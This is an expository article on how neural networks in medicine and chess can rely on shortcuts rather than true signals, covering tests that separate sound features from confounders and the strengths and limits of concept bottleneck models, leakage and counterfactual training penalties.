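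For breast cancer, the team trained separate networks for each grade. The AUC for TP53 was about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a network trained on all grades together, though the smaller training sets could explain some of the difference. To check whether differences between populations explained the results, the team repeated the analysis on 717 White patients and found the same pattern. For one hormone receptor, the AUC was 0.85 across all grades and 0.66 in grade 1.

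University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that the networks were just over 80% accurate for some markers, while the pathologist's grade alone was about 75% accurate. For those markers, the network would give a hospital little information beyond what is already in the pathology report.

The grade may not be merely a shortcut, because a mutation can make a tumour more aggressive, and this may show in the tissue as a high grade. In that case, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the mutation's real effect along with the misleading correlation. A drop in AUC within a grade therefore shows that the network depended on features linked to the grade, but those features may still be related to the mutation.

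That objection matters less when two markers require different drugs. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur alongside microsatellite instability, an accumulation of errors in repeated stretches of DNA. Networks that predicted one marker did worse when the team divided patients by the other. Tumours with the instability often respond to immunotherapy, whereas doctors treat a common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the BRAF protein and related signals. A network that fails to distinguish the two markers could have a high AUC and still lead doctors to choose the wrong drug.

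The same network might be useful for deciding which patients to send for laboratory tests first. Dawood and colleagues accept that use, with caution, but don't accept using the network to replace the tests. Whether relying on a related sign is an error depends on the decision the network is used for and on whether the two signs still occur together in the next group of patients.

### A chess concept that grandmasters could learn

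Chess provides the clearest evidence that a network can rely on valid signals that people haven't named, because the quality of a move doesn't depend on a scanner or a hospital. Schut and colleagues searched for such signals in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that consistently separated the line of play it preferred from a line that its search had rated lower.

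Most directions found this way are not useful, so the team filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one direction, and kept the direction only if the weaker version then matched the stronger one more often on other positions of that kind. They judged whether a concept was new to people by checking whether activations from AlphaZero's games described it better than activations from human games did.

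Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions chosen to illustrate the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. This is weak evidence about how much they learned, because there were only four players and no comparison group, and some of the gain could have come from practice or easier positions. The players also learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. Still, AlphaZero is far stronger than any human player, so it probably relies on some things that people haven't named.

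### Pain that the standard grade misses

In medicine, the best-known case that may not be an error involves knee pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade. This could be because the pain has causes outside the knee, or because the grade misses something inside it.

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the standard grade a doctor had given. Comparing patients with the same grade reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while comparing patients with the same predicted pain reduced it by 43%.

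The choice of label made this possible. A network trained to copy the doctor's grade would have been rewarded for missing whatever the doctor missed. The result suggests that the X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the standard scale leaves out, though it doesn't identify them. Such omissions are plausible in a scale from 1957.

A shortcut is a serious possibility because these X-rays came from the same study as the ones used to predict who drank beer. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, even though doctors can't. A network that predicted more pain for every Black patient would account for the entire gap without detecting any damage to the knee. The 43% alone doesn't rule out that the network did this to some extent.

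A better test is whether the predictions track pain among patients of the same race. Comparing one patient's two knees is stricter, because both knees share the patient's race and diet, and usually the clinic and X-ray machine. If the network predicts more pain for the knee that hurts more, most of the shortcuts suggested by the beer study can't explain the difference.

### DNA fragments in Alzheimer's disease

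Researchers can go further if they work out which feature the network uses. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to do this for a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers that the company Prima Mente built to analyse DNA. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect the disease from these fragments.

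Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects which genes are active, so the team expected the classifier to rely on it. Using probes, the team could decode both methylation and DNA fragment length from the model's activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and calculated how sensitive the diagnosis was to each. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

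The team then measured fragment lengths directly, without the large model. They took seven measurements for each of 354 regions of DNA and kept the 11 of these 2,478 that were most consistently useful in the training data. A simple logistic regression on those 11 had an AUC of 0.78 in a separate group of 25 people. Similar classifiers built on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54. A classifier that combined all three sources had an AUC of 0.84 on the same people, but only 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, so it wasn't just detecting general brain damage.

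Measuring the feature directly improves on a heat map or an unexplained score because any laboratory can now try to repeat the result. But 25 people is a very small sample, and the training group had only 81. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the data don't clearly show that fragment length works better.

Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length might reflect either the disease or how the samples were collected. Sample collection is a plausible cause because the DNA in a blood sample can change while it stands before processing. The second group makes an effect specific to one laboratory less likely, but it can't rule out a difference in handling that both groups shared.

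### An imaging pattern without a name

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, searched much more broadly. They gathered abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They ran these through existing models and used sparse autoencoders to split the models' activations into 4,285 features. They then checked whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses recorded one to four years after the scan.

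They found 4,463 associations, involving 397 of the features, that remained significant after a strict correction for about 600,000 comparisons. In new patients, 69% replicated in an internal test group and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, the team could test only the features from scans and reports, and 55% of the associations with those features replicated.

The researchers named each feature by comparing the reports of patients in whom it was strongly active with those of patients in whom it was inactive. This gave an adequate description for 52.5% of the features from scans. A feature without a description isn't necessarily new to medicine. When radiologists looked at scans with one such feature, I76, they easily recognised severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports hadn't consistently mentioned. The feature predicted later sepsis, which fits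 earlier evidence that bacteria can escape from an obstructed bowel.

Another feature, I87, was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other. It often appeared in patients whose gallbladder had been removed, but neither that nor any other known finding fully explained it. To find out what activated it, the team covered small cubes of 15 patients' scans and traced it to the liver, the spleen, the veins that drain into the liver, and the first part of the small intestine.

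To see whether known conditions could explain such associations, they fitted the model

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \theta T + r(W)$$

Here $Y$ is the later diagnosis, $T$ is the strength of the feature, and $W$ is a set of possible confounders, including age, sex, body mass, smoking and up to ten other features. The function $r$ can take almost any shape, so it can capture complicated effects of the confounders. The parameter $\theta$ measures what the feature adds to what the confounders already predict, and is zero if it adds nothing.

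Only 26.8% of the original associations remained. A feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68 associations, which makes sense because such fluid usually results from an illness that other features also detect. I87 kept 52 of its 96 associations.

Holland and colleagues suggest that I87 may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease throughout the body. It could also reflect how doctors treat patients who are already ill. For example, the brightness of the veins around the liver in a CT scan depends partly on when staff inject the contrast dye, and staff may scan sicker patients differently. If hospitals share such habits, the same pattern would appear at several sites even if it didn't reflect anything in the body. The team's adjustment accounts only for measured confounders, and they say their results were sensitive to a rule they used to choose those confounders.

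The features seem to contain useful information. The team collected 411 published markers for 21 diagnoses, and adding ten Glyph features per diagnosis raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774, though the AUC for dementia did not improve. Many of the added features had familiar names, such as splenomegaly (an enlarged spleen), so the gain doesn't measure the value of unfamiliar ones. The scan model also wasn't trained only to output a diagnosis, so the study shows which features its activations contain, not which ones a diagnostic network would use.

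### Should doctors insist on signs they know?

If valid signals can be unfamiliar to people, a rule that networks must use familiar ones would exclude some valid signals. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for restricting opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. For decisions that seriously affect people's lives, she wants models whose reasoning people can follow from the start.

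Rudin also argues that this does not usually reduce accuracy, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. For example, a few short rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. People can also check such rules for mistakes, which is difficult with the score's secret formula of more than a hundred inputs.

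Rudin asks for models that people can understand, but such models don't have to use established signs. An understandable model could include the length of DNA fragments, for example. For images, though, the easiest way to make a model understandable is to build it from findings that doctors can already name, and in practice that would exclude whatever Pierson's network detected.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He would judge a system by whether careful tests have shown that it is reliable for a specific task. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, he argues, so requiring every decision to fit them could exclude useful tools. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works.

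In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that current explanations are too unreliable to justify trusting an individual diagnosis, and that thorough validation at the home hospital and elsewhere protects patients more directly. They still consider explanations useful for auditing a model's general behaviour.

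The comparison with aspirin offers limited reassurance. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and trials can assign it at random, so that who receives it doesn't depend on anything else about the patient. An image classifier's input changes with the camera, the staff and the mix of patients, and nobody assigns the features in an image at random. Zech and colleagues could have tested their network on any number of new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH and kept getting about 0.93. D'Amour and colleagues found a related problem in retinal networks, which had similar results on familiar cameras but different results on a new one.

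Familiar signs aren't always reliable either. Tumour grade is one of the most familiar signs in pathology, but networks that relied on it to predict mutations got worse when the link between grade and the mutation changed. Because unfamiliar signs can also be sound, familiarity alone doesn't show whether a network is using a shortcut for a particular label.

London's position seems stronger if "validated" means tested under conditions that would expose a shortcut. Most validation doesn't meet that standard, because testing on new patients from the same source preserves the misleading correlations in the training data. Rudin's position is stronger where a readable model is about as accurate, because there is then little reason to accept the extra risk of an opaque one. A pathologist's grade is nearly such a readable model for predicting several of the tumour markers.

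### Tests that separate a sound feature from a shortcut

The most direct test changes how the data are recorded while keeping the patient the same. Winkler's team did this with ink markings on skin. Researchers could also X-ray the same knee on two machines, or divide one blood sample and process the halves at different times. If the network's diagnosis changes between the two versions, it depends at least partly on how the data were recorded.

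The opposite test is to keep the recording conditions the same while the disease changes. If the network's pain score reflects damage inside the knee, it should rise as a patient's knee gets worse, even when the same clinic takes every X-ray on the same machine. It should also help predict who benefits from knee surgery. A score based on the clinic or on race would not rise with the damage or help predict who benefits.

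When researchers can't repeat the recording, they can compare patients within groups that share a hospital, a scanner or a tumour grade, as Dawood and colleagues did. This works only for variables that somebody recorded. It can also remove a real signal if the grouping variable is an effect of the disease.

Testing at new hospitals is most informative when the suspected shortcut works differently there. Indiana was a useful test for the pneumonia network because it wasn't one of the hospitals whose disease rates the network could have learned. A hospital with the same practices as those in the training data would have been a much easier test. Repeating a result at three sites, as in the Glyph study, is more convincing if those sites are known to scan and treat patients differently.

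The beer study suggests an easy check that researchers could run before announcing any new sign. They can train the same kind of network on the same images to predict something that the body part can't plausibly reveal. If the network succeeds, the images contain clues about the clinic or the patient's background, and the proposed sign has to outperform those clues. A failure is less informative, because the implausible label may be unrelated to the clues that help predict the real label.

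Teaching a feature to people, as Schut and colleagues did, shows that it is consistent enough to learn. In chess, this also comes close to showing that the feature is sound, because players can see whether it helps them find better moves. The same isn't true in medicine, since a radiologist could just as easily learn to diagnose from the tag in the corner of an image.

*Shortcuts Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, a review, notes that researchers have applied tools for assessing and reducing bias mostly outside medicine. Even a feature that passes all these tests may have an unknown cause, as lithium's effect does. Finding the cause takes laboratory work. For fragment length, that would mean showing that Alzheimer's disease changes how dying cells cut up their DNA.

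## Does training on the indicators themselves solve the problem?

If diagnosis labels don't determine which features a network uses, an obvious remedy is to label the indicators too. A radiologist who grades a knee can also record the size of the spurs and the width of the joint space, and researchers can then train the network to predict those values as an intermediate step in predicting the grade. Researchers had built systems like this before deep learning became dominant, but end-to-end networks surpassed them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues returned to the idea in 2020 and called this kind of network a concept bottleneck model.

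### How a concept bottleneck works

The model has two stages. The first is a network $g$ that turns the X-ray $x$ into one number per indicator, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The second, $f$, computes the grade from those numbers alone, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. A researcher can easily convert an ordinary network into this model by shrinking one layer to one output per indicator (ten for the knee) and adding a loss that compares each output with the radiologist's score.

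Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns to compute the grade from the radiologists' own scores, while $g$ separately learns to predict those scores, and the two meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ makes. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce

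$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{indicator } j}$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the outputs of $g$ close to the radiologists' scores, while a small one lets them move away from those scores if that makes the predicted grade more accurate. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network with one narrow layer.

The team compared the three with end-to-end training on the knee X-rays and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They merged the two lowest knee grades, so the scale runs from 0 to 3, and they measured the knee error as root mean square error on that scale.

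| Training | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On knees, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential version matched the end-to-end network with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, all three bottlenecks did worse than the end-to-end network. The labels probably explain part of the difference, since the Kellgren-Lawrence scale defines a knee's grade by the same indicators that are in the bottleneck, whereas nobody defines a species by a list of 112 attributes.

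Koh and colleagues also offer a simple theory of when a bottleneck should help. Suppose that both stages are linear, that the input has $d$ numbers and the bottleneck $k$, and that the recorded indicators and labels contain random noise with variances $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$. With a very large training set, the error that independent training adds to the unavoidable minimum, divided by what end-to-end training adds, is at most

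$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

If there are a tenth as many indicators as inputs, and the label is four times as noisy as the indicators, the ratio is at most 0.28. Image networks aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a few cleanly recorded indicators can help as much as many extra images.

To test whether bottlenecks resist shortcuts, the team cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background, so one species might always appear in a forest. They then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The end-to-end network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so birds with black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to the attribute.

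That protection depends on how well the shortcut predicts the indicator. In the hospital example, the tag matches the spur in 86% of films, so it is a good clue to both the spur and the disease. Training the first stage on spur labels still favors detecting the spur itself, which would raise accuracy from 86% to 100%, but it also favors using the tag whenever the spur is hard to see.

### Correcting an indicator by hand

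A bottleneck gives the radiologist a score for each indicator that can be edited, which an end-to-end network lacks. Suppose the second stage computes the grade by adding the narrowing score to half the spur score, and the first stage gives a knee 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The grade is then 2. If the radiologist sees that the "spur" is a blemish on the film, they can set its score to 0, and the grade falls to 1.

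Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten indicators reduced the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, and a person under time pressure would make some mistakes, so the gain in a clinic could be smaller.

Independent training gave slightly worse grades than the other methods of training on indicators before any correction, but the best grades once the team had corrected all ten indicators, because its second stage had been trained on true scores. In a joint model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, replacing the predicted indicators with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. That model's "bone spur" output no longer matched what radiologists mean by the term, so its second stage could not use the true values correctly.

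A hospital also can't tell from a model's accuracy alone how well corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues replaced the second stage with a purely linear one, the model was about as accurate as before without corrections, but corrections improved it less. The researchers couldn't explain why.

### What else a score can carry

The bottleneck guarantees that the grade depends only on the indicator scores. But each score can take many values, so it can carry information about the label beyond the indicator it is meant to measure. This extra information is called concept leakage.

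Suppose that the hospital's model has a single indicator, the bone spur, and that any score above 0.5 counts as "spur present". Its first stage could give these scores:

| Film | Spur score | How a doctor reads it | What the second stage outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no spur, no tag | 0.2 | no spur | healthy |
| no spur, tag | 0.4 | no spur | diseased |
| spur, no tag | 0.6 | spur | healthy |
| spur, tag | 0.8 | spur | diseased |

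Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the spur detector is 100% accurate. But the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 shows whether there is a tag, and a nonlinear second stage can learn to base the diagnosis on the tag. The diagnosis is then right 95% of the time at the first hospital, which is more than is possible with any rule based on the spur alone, and 50% of the time at the second.

A doctor's correction can also change the diagnosis for the wrong reason. Suppose a film has a spur but no tag, and the model gives the spur a score of 0.6 and classifies the film as healthy. The doctor agrees that there is a spur and sets the score to 1. If the second stage treats any film scoring above 0.7 as tagged, the diagnosis changes to "diseased", although she only confirmed the spur that the model had already detected.

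Joint training directly rewards this kind of code, because the extra information lowers the label loss. In 2021, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues showed that the indicator outputs of jointly trained bottlenecks contain information beyond the indicators. That same year, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues extended the claim to every bottleneck that passes on soft scores, which are degrees of confidence rather than yes-or-no answers.

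Leakage can occur even when the first stage estimates the indicators as well as possible. If a film is too blurred to show whether there is a spur, the best estimate of the probability of a spur at the first hospital is 0.86 with a tag and 0.14 without one, so the score reveals whether the film has a tag. Independent training helps because the second stage learns only from the true indicator values, and so never learns to infer the tag from the scores. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 also helps, but it discards legitimate uncertainty, and a first stage with a hundred indicators could still pass on information by getting a few of them wrong.

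Part of the joint model's advantage on birds may therefore be leakage. It predicted the attributes slightly more accurately than the other two versions, but the perfect spur detector above shows that accurate predictions are only weak evidence against leakage.

### The right answer from the wrong pixels

The first stage is itself an end-to-end network, trained on the label "bone spur" instead of "arthritis". An indicator label doesn't determine which features the network uses to predict it, for the same reasons that a diagnosis label doesn't.

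In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher removed the bill from a photograph of a bird. A model trained on the 112 attributes still confidently reported the bill's colour, length and shape. It remained confident about two of the three when they removed the whole head. Attributes tend to occur together in birds, so the rest of the body is a good guide to what the bill looks like.

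They then measured the effect of correlation with computer-generated scenes containing two to four solid shapes. In the training scenes, they varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) appeared together, and in the test scenes the two were unrelated. The model almost always recognised the torus. Its accuracy on the icosphere dropped only when the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time, apparently because it had learned to recognise only the torus and reported both shapes whenever it saw one.

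The shapes experiment is mildly encouraging for arthritis, where bone spurs and narrowing usually advance together. It suggests that a model can separate two correlated indicators if it sees enough exceptions. Heidemann and colleagues got promising first results by training a separate model for each indicator and giving extra weight to images that showed only one of a pair. This weighting is impossible when two indicators always appear together.

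They also propose a check that needs no editing. A tester compares a model's accuracy on images that have both indicators or neither with its accuracy on images that have only one. On birds, the gap was widest for the most strongly correlated attributes. The check isn't conclusive, though. Judging by the accuracies for the digits 1 and 2 on German traffic signs, the model seemed to have a problem with the 2 but not the 1. But erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both.

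Margeloiu's team had also made heat maps for bird attributes, which didn't match anything meaningful in the pictures. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the annotations were the cause. The bird collection gives every member of a species the same attributes, even if the bird is young or the photograph crops out its tail. So they generated pictures of three playing cards in which every annotated card was visible. The indicators were the cards, and the label was the poker hand.

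In one version, any three of the 52 cards could appear together. In a second, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. The models identified the cards with more than 99.9% accuracy in both. In the first version, 70% to 80% of the positive credit in the heat map fell on the right card for most indicators. For a network trained without card labels, the share was 30% to 40%, about what would be expected by chance with three cards. In the second version, the share was also low for most indicators. The two and four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the model could not learn from training which was which.

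The fixed hands also produced leakage. The model's score for the four of clubs could accurately predict the six and nine of diamonds, even though those cards never appeared in the same hand as the four of clubs.

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays, with 13 findings as indicators. With the original annotations, which a program had extracted from radiology reports, the heat maps for different findings highlighted different places. When the team kept only X-rays that shared one fixed set of findings, the maps for those findings looked much alike. But even with the original annotations, at best just under 40% of the credit fell inside radiologists' outlines, and for some findings, such as lung opacity, the restricted set of X-rays gave better results.

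These heat maps have all the weaknesses described earlier, but the comparison is still informative, because a method that merely traced outlines would have drawn much the same maps however the researchers arranged the labels. Accurate annotations and varied combinations seem to help a model use the right pixels. For a hospital, that means recording what is visible in each image and including unusual patients in the collection.

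### Penalising the wrong part of the image

Another remedy is to mark where the evidence is. In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez added a penalty to the loss for relying on irrelevant regions. In simplified form, a person sets $A_i$ to 1 for each irrelevant pixel and to 0 elsewhere, and training reduces

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_i \left(A_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

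where $S$ is the network's score. The network pays whenever a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change its output.

The method is weak because it only measures the effect of small changes. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero, so the network can depend on the tag with little penalty.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, penalise larger changes instead. During training, their program looks for a counterfactual image $x^*$, the smallest edit to $x$ that would reverse the verdict. It then adds up the edits that fall outside the area a radiologist has marked, where $m$ is 1 inside the area and 0 outside:

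$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert (x_i^* - x_i)\odot(1 - m_i)\big\rVert_1$$

Training penalizes the network if changing a symbol in the corner of the image is the easiest way to reverse its diagnosis. A fuller version of the method first predicts attributes such as spiculation (spikes around the edge of a growth) and computes the diagnosis from those. It adds a second penalty for using attributes that don't explain the radiologist's decision.

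The team tested this on CT scans of lung nodules and on mammograms of breast masses. They put a plus sign in the corner of every malignant training image and a minus sign in every benign one, then assigned the signs at random in the test images.

| Training | Accuracy, lung | Accuracy, breast | Share of heat map in the marked area, lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 53.5% | 59.2% | 6% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 65.6% | 55.9% | 3% |
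| Counterfactual penalty | 70.1% | 63.3% | 59% |
| Counterfactual penalty with attributes | 72.2% | 65.6% | 75% |
| Network shown only the marked area | 78.9% | 72.6% | 100% |

The counterfactual penalty helped in both tasks. The older penalty seems to have helped on the lung task, even though its heat maps were no closer to the nodules, so the last column is a doubtful measure of what the networks used. Even the best version was still six or seven points below a network that had no access to the symbol.

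A symbol in the corner is also the easiest case for this method. The penalty can't detect a shortcut inside the marked area, such as the contrast that one scanner gives to the edge of a nodule. It also discourages the network from using real signs of disease outside the area. The earlier studies of glaucoma and blurred mammograms suggest that images can contain useful information where doctors don't look.

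### Separating a confounder from the disease

A mask doesn't help against a shortcut that has no specific location in the image, such as the patient's sex. Müller and Berens deliberately linked sex to fluid around the lungs in their training X-rays, and also benchmarked several remedies.

The simplest, rebalancing, shows the rare combinations more often during training until sex and fluid are no longer linked. A more elaborate one splits the network's internal representation into two parts, $z_1$ for the disease and $z_2$ for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence $D$ between them:

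$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

One version set $D$ to distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are completely independent. To check the separation, the team tried to predict the confounder from the disease part, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the retinal scans, the confounder was an artificial filter.

| Method | AUC with link reversed, chest | Sex readable from $z_1$ | AUC with link reversed, retina | Filter readable from $z_1$ |
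|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Both | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |

On chest X-rays, nearly all the improvement came from rebalancing. Sex remained partly readable afterwards, but it mostly stopped distorting the network's predictions. On retinal scans, the combination did better than either method alone, though rebalancing's results varied a lot between runs. Another method, which penalises an estimate of the information the two parts share, reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.97 without rebalancing. Training the network to stop a rival classifier from detecting the confounder was less reliable, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.93.

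These are large improvements for a modest effort, but somebody has to know about the confounder and record it for every training image. Removing one confounder also leaves others that the network can use in place of the indicators. A network that no longer uses the patient's sex may use the lungs or the scanner instead.

### Depression and the symptom questionnaire

Constraining a network to use indicators can help it work on data from a new source, which is the real test of the constraint. Thong Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2022 on programs that detect depression from social media posts. They constrained their detectors, to different degrees, to look for the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that clinicians use for screening. They trained the detectors on one collection of posts and tested them on another. The constrained detectors transferred substantially better than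 a standard language-model classifier and remained competitive on posts from the collection used for training.

This is some of the most direct evidence that the constraint can be worthwhile, but the symptom detectors were imperfect. Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAT* that the questionnaire model learned from noisy labels.

Symptoms in text can mislead in the same way as bills on birds. Many systems first select a user's posts by comparing them with descriptions of symptoms. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the post "Cry. A movie so beautiful!", which such a system might select because crying is a symptom of depression. To avoid this, they trained a scorer on 6,115 posts that people had rated for severity, and used it both to select posts and to help classify users. On one English collection, their system had an F1 score of 0.640, compared with 0.570 to 0.579 for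 three earlier systems and 0.632 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4.

Zheng and colleagues' system reports the symptoms that received the most weight, but it isn't a bottleneck. The final classifier receives long lists of numbers that summarise the posts, grouped by symptom, and it can use any information in those numbers. They also trained and tested the user classifier within each collection, so their scores don't show whether attention to symptoms helps on other collections, which Nguyen's experiment did test.

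### Masking the indicators in recent medical systems

Bottlenecks for medical images have largely closed the accuracy gap. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) represent each indicator by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and their model passes information between related indicators. They tested it on breast ultrasound, photographs of skin, and ultrasound scans of the placenta, where the task is to grade a dangerous condition in which the placenta grows too deeply into the womb.

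| Images | Ordinary network | Plain bottleneck | New bottleneck | Indicator AUC, new bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta | 78.2% | 75.9% | 79.9% | 0.71 |
| Breast | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.1% | 0.64 |
| Skin | 77.9% | 72.4% | 77.5% | 0.62 |

The middle columns give diagnostic accuracy. The collections are small, and the breast results in particular varied by several points between runs, so it is best to treat the new design and the ordinary network as equally accurate.

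The last column is more worrying because, on placenta scans, the model had an AUC of 0.93 for the diagnosis but only 0.71 for the indicators that are supposed to explain it. A list of numbers can leak far more information than a single score, and the model may well be passing along some of the diagnostic information this way.

To check that the diagnosis relied on the indicators, Yang and colleagues set to zero every indicator that scored above a threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.1, the AUC for the placenta fell from 0.867 to 0.702, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.4%. They conclude that the classifier relies strongly on the predicted concepts, but the design guarantees this, because the second stage has no other input. Performance would also fall in a model whose indicators carried only leaked information. Replacing wrong indicators with right ones would better test whether the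 indicators have their intended meaning. The team give one example of this, a breast scan on which correcting "skin thickening" changed the diagnosis from benign to malignant.

Masking is much more informative when the model has another route to the answer. Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, built such a hybrid for CT scans. Its first stage predicts eight attributes that radiologists rate, such as spiculation and calcification. The final score for malignancy adds a contribution from these attributes to one that comes straight from the image features:

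$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{\text{image}} + w \cdot \text{score}_{\text{attributes}}$$

The model had an AUC of 0.944 on test scans from the collection it had trained on. When Ali and colleagues set all the attributes to zero, none of the 158 diagnoses changed, and the average predicted probability moved by about 0.002. Shuffling the attributes between patients or replacing them with the radiologists' own ratings also changed no diagnoses, so a doctor could correct every attribute on the screen without changing the diagnosis.

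The knee grader of Irfan and colleagues also received both the image and measurements, and it did much worse on severe cases without the measurements of the joint gap. So a hybrid may or may not use its indicators, and only a test like this one can show whether it does.

The attributes did appear to help during training. Without attribute labels, the AUC on validation scans was 0.906, compared with 0.952 for the full model. Learning to predict spiculation presumably gave the network better image features, which it then used directly. A version restricted to the attributes reached 0.944, so a strict bottleneck would have lowered the AUC only slightly. At the same sensitivity, however, that version correctly cleared 81% of benign nodules, compared with 89% for the full model. Each figure comes from a single training run.

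Attribute training didn't make the model robust. Its AUC was 0.787 on scans from a second collection. Ali and colleagues didn't test the attributes-only version there, so it's unclear whether a strict bottleneck would have done better. The "malignant" labels in both collections are radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results, and the team excluded the 58.5% of nodules in the main collection that had intermediate ratings.

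### What the constraint costs

The most visible drawback is the annotation work. Koh and colleagues needed ten indicator scores for each of tens of thousands of knee X-rays. They argue that this can still be worthwhile, because a doctor who is already reading an image can add a few scores with little extra effort, while recruiting another patient may be expensive or involve an invasive procedure. Yang and colleagues reduced the labeling needed by estimating missing indicator labels from similar images. Their model was 78.8% accurate with indicator labels on 40% of the placenta scans and 76.9% accurate with labels on 10%. They compiled their list of 45 placenta indicators by having an AI model propose candidates, which two senior radiologists then confirmed.

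A list of indicators can also be incomplete, and a strict bottleneck can't use a sign that is missing from the list. This hardly matters for the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, but it could matter a lot for a label such as pain, as Pierson's network suggests. Koh and colleagues discuss adding a direct route from the image to the diagnosis to make up for missing indicators, but warn that this route may duplicate the indicators, so that correcting one no longer changes the diagnosis as intended. The lung nodule model made its diagnosis without using the indicators.

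In the hospital example, a strict bottleneck with the spur as its only indicator, and no leakage, seems to lose five points of accuracy at the first hospital, but at the second it is forty points more accurate than the end-to-end network. If the end-to-end network's extra five points at the first hospital had come from a real sign of disease that nobody had named, giving them up would have harmed patients at both hospitals. Test images from the first hospital can't show whether the extra accuracy comes from such a sign or from a feature that misleads the network at the second hospital.
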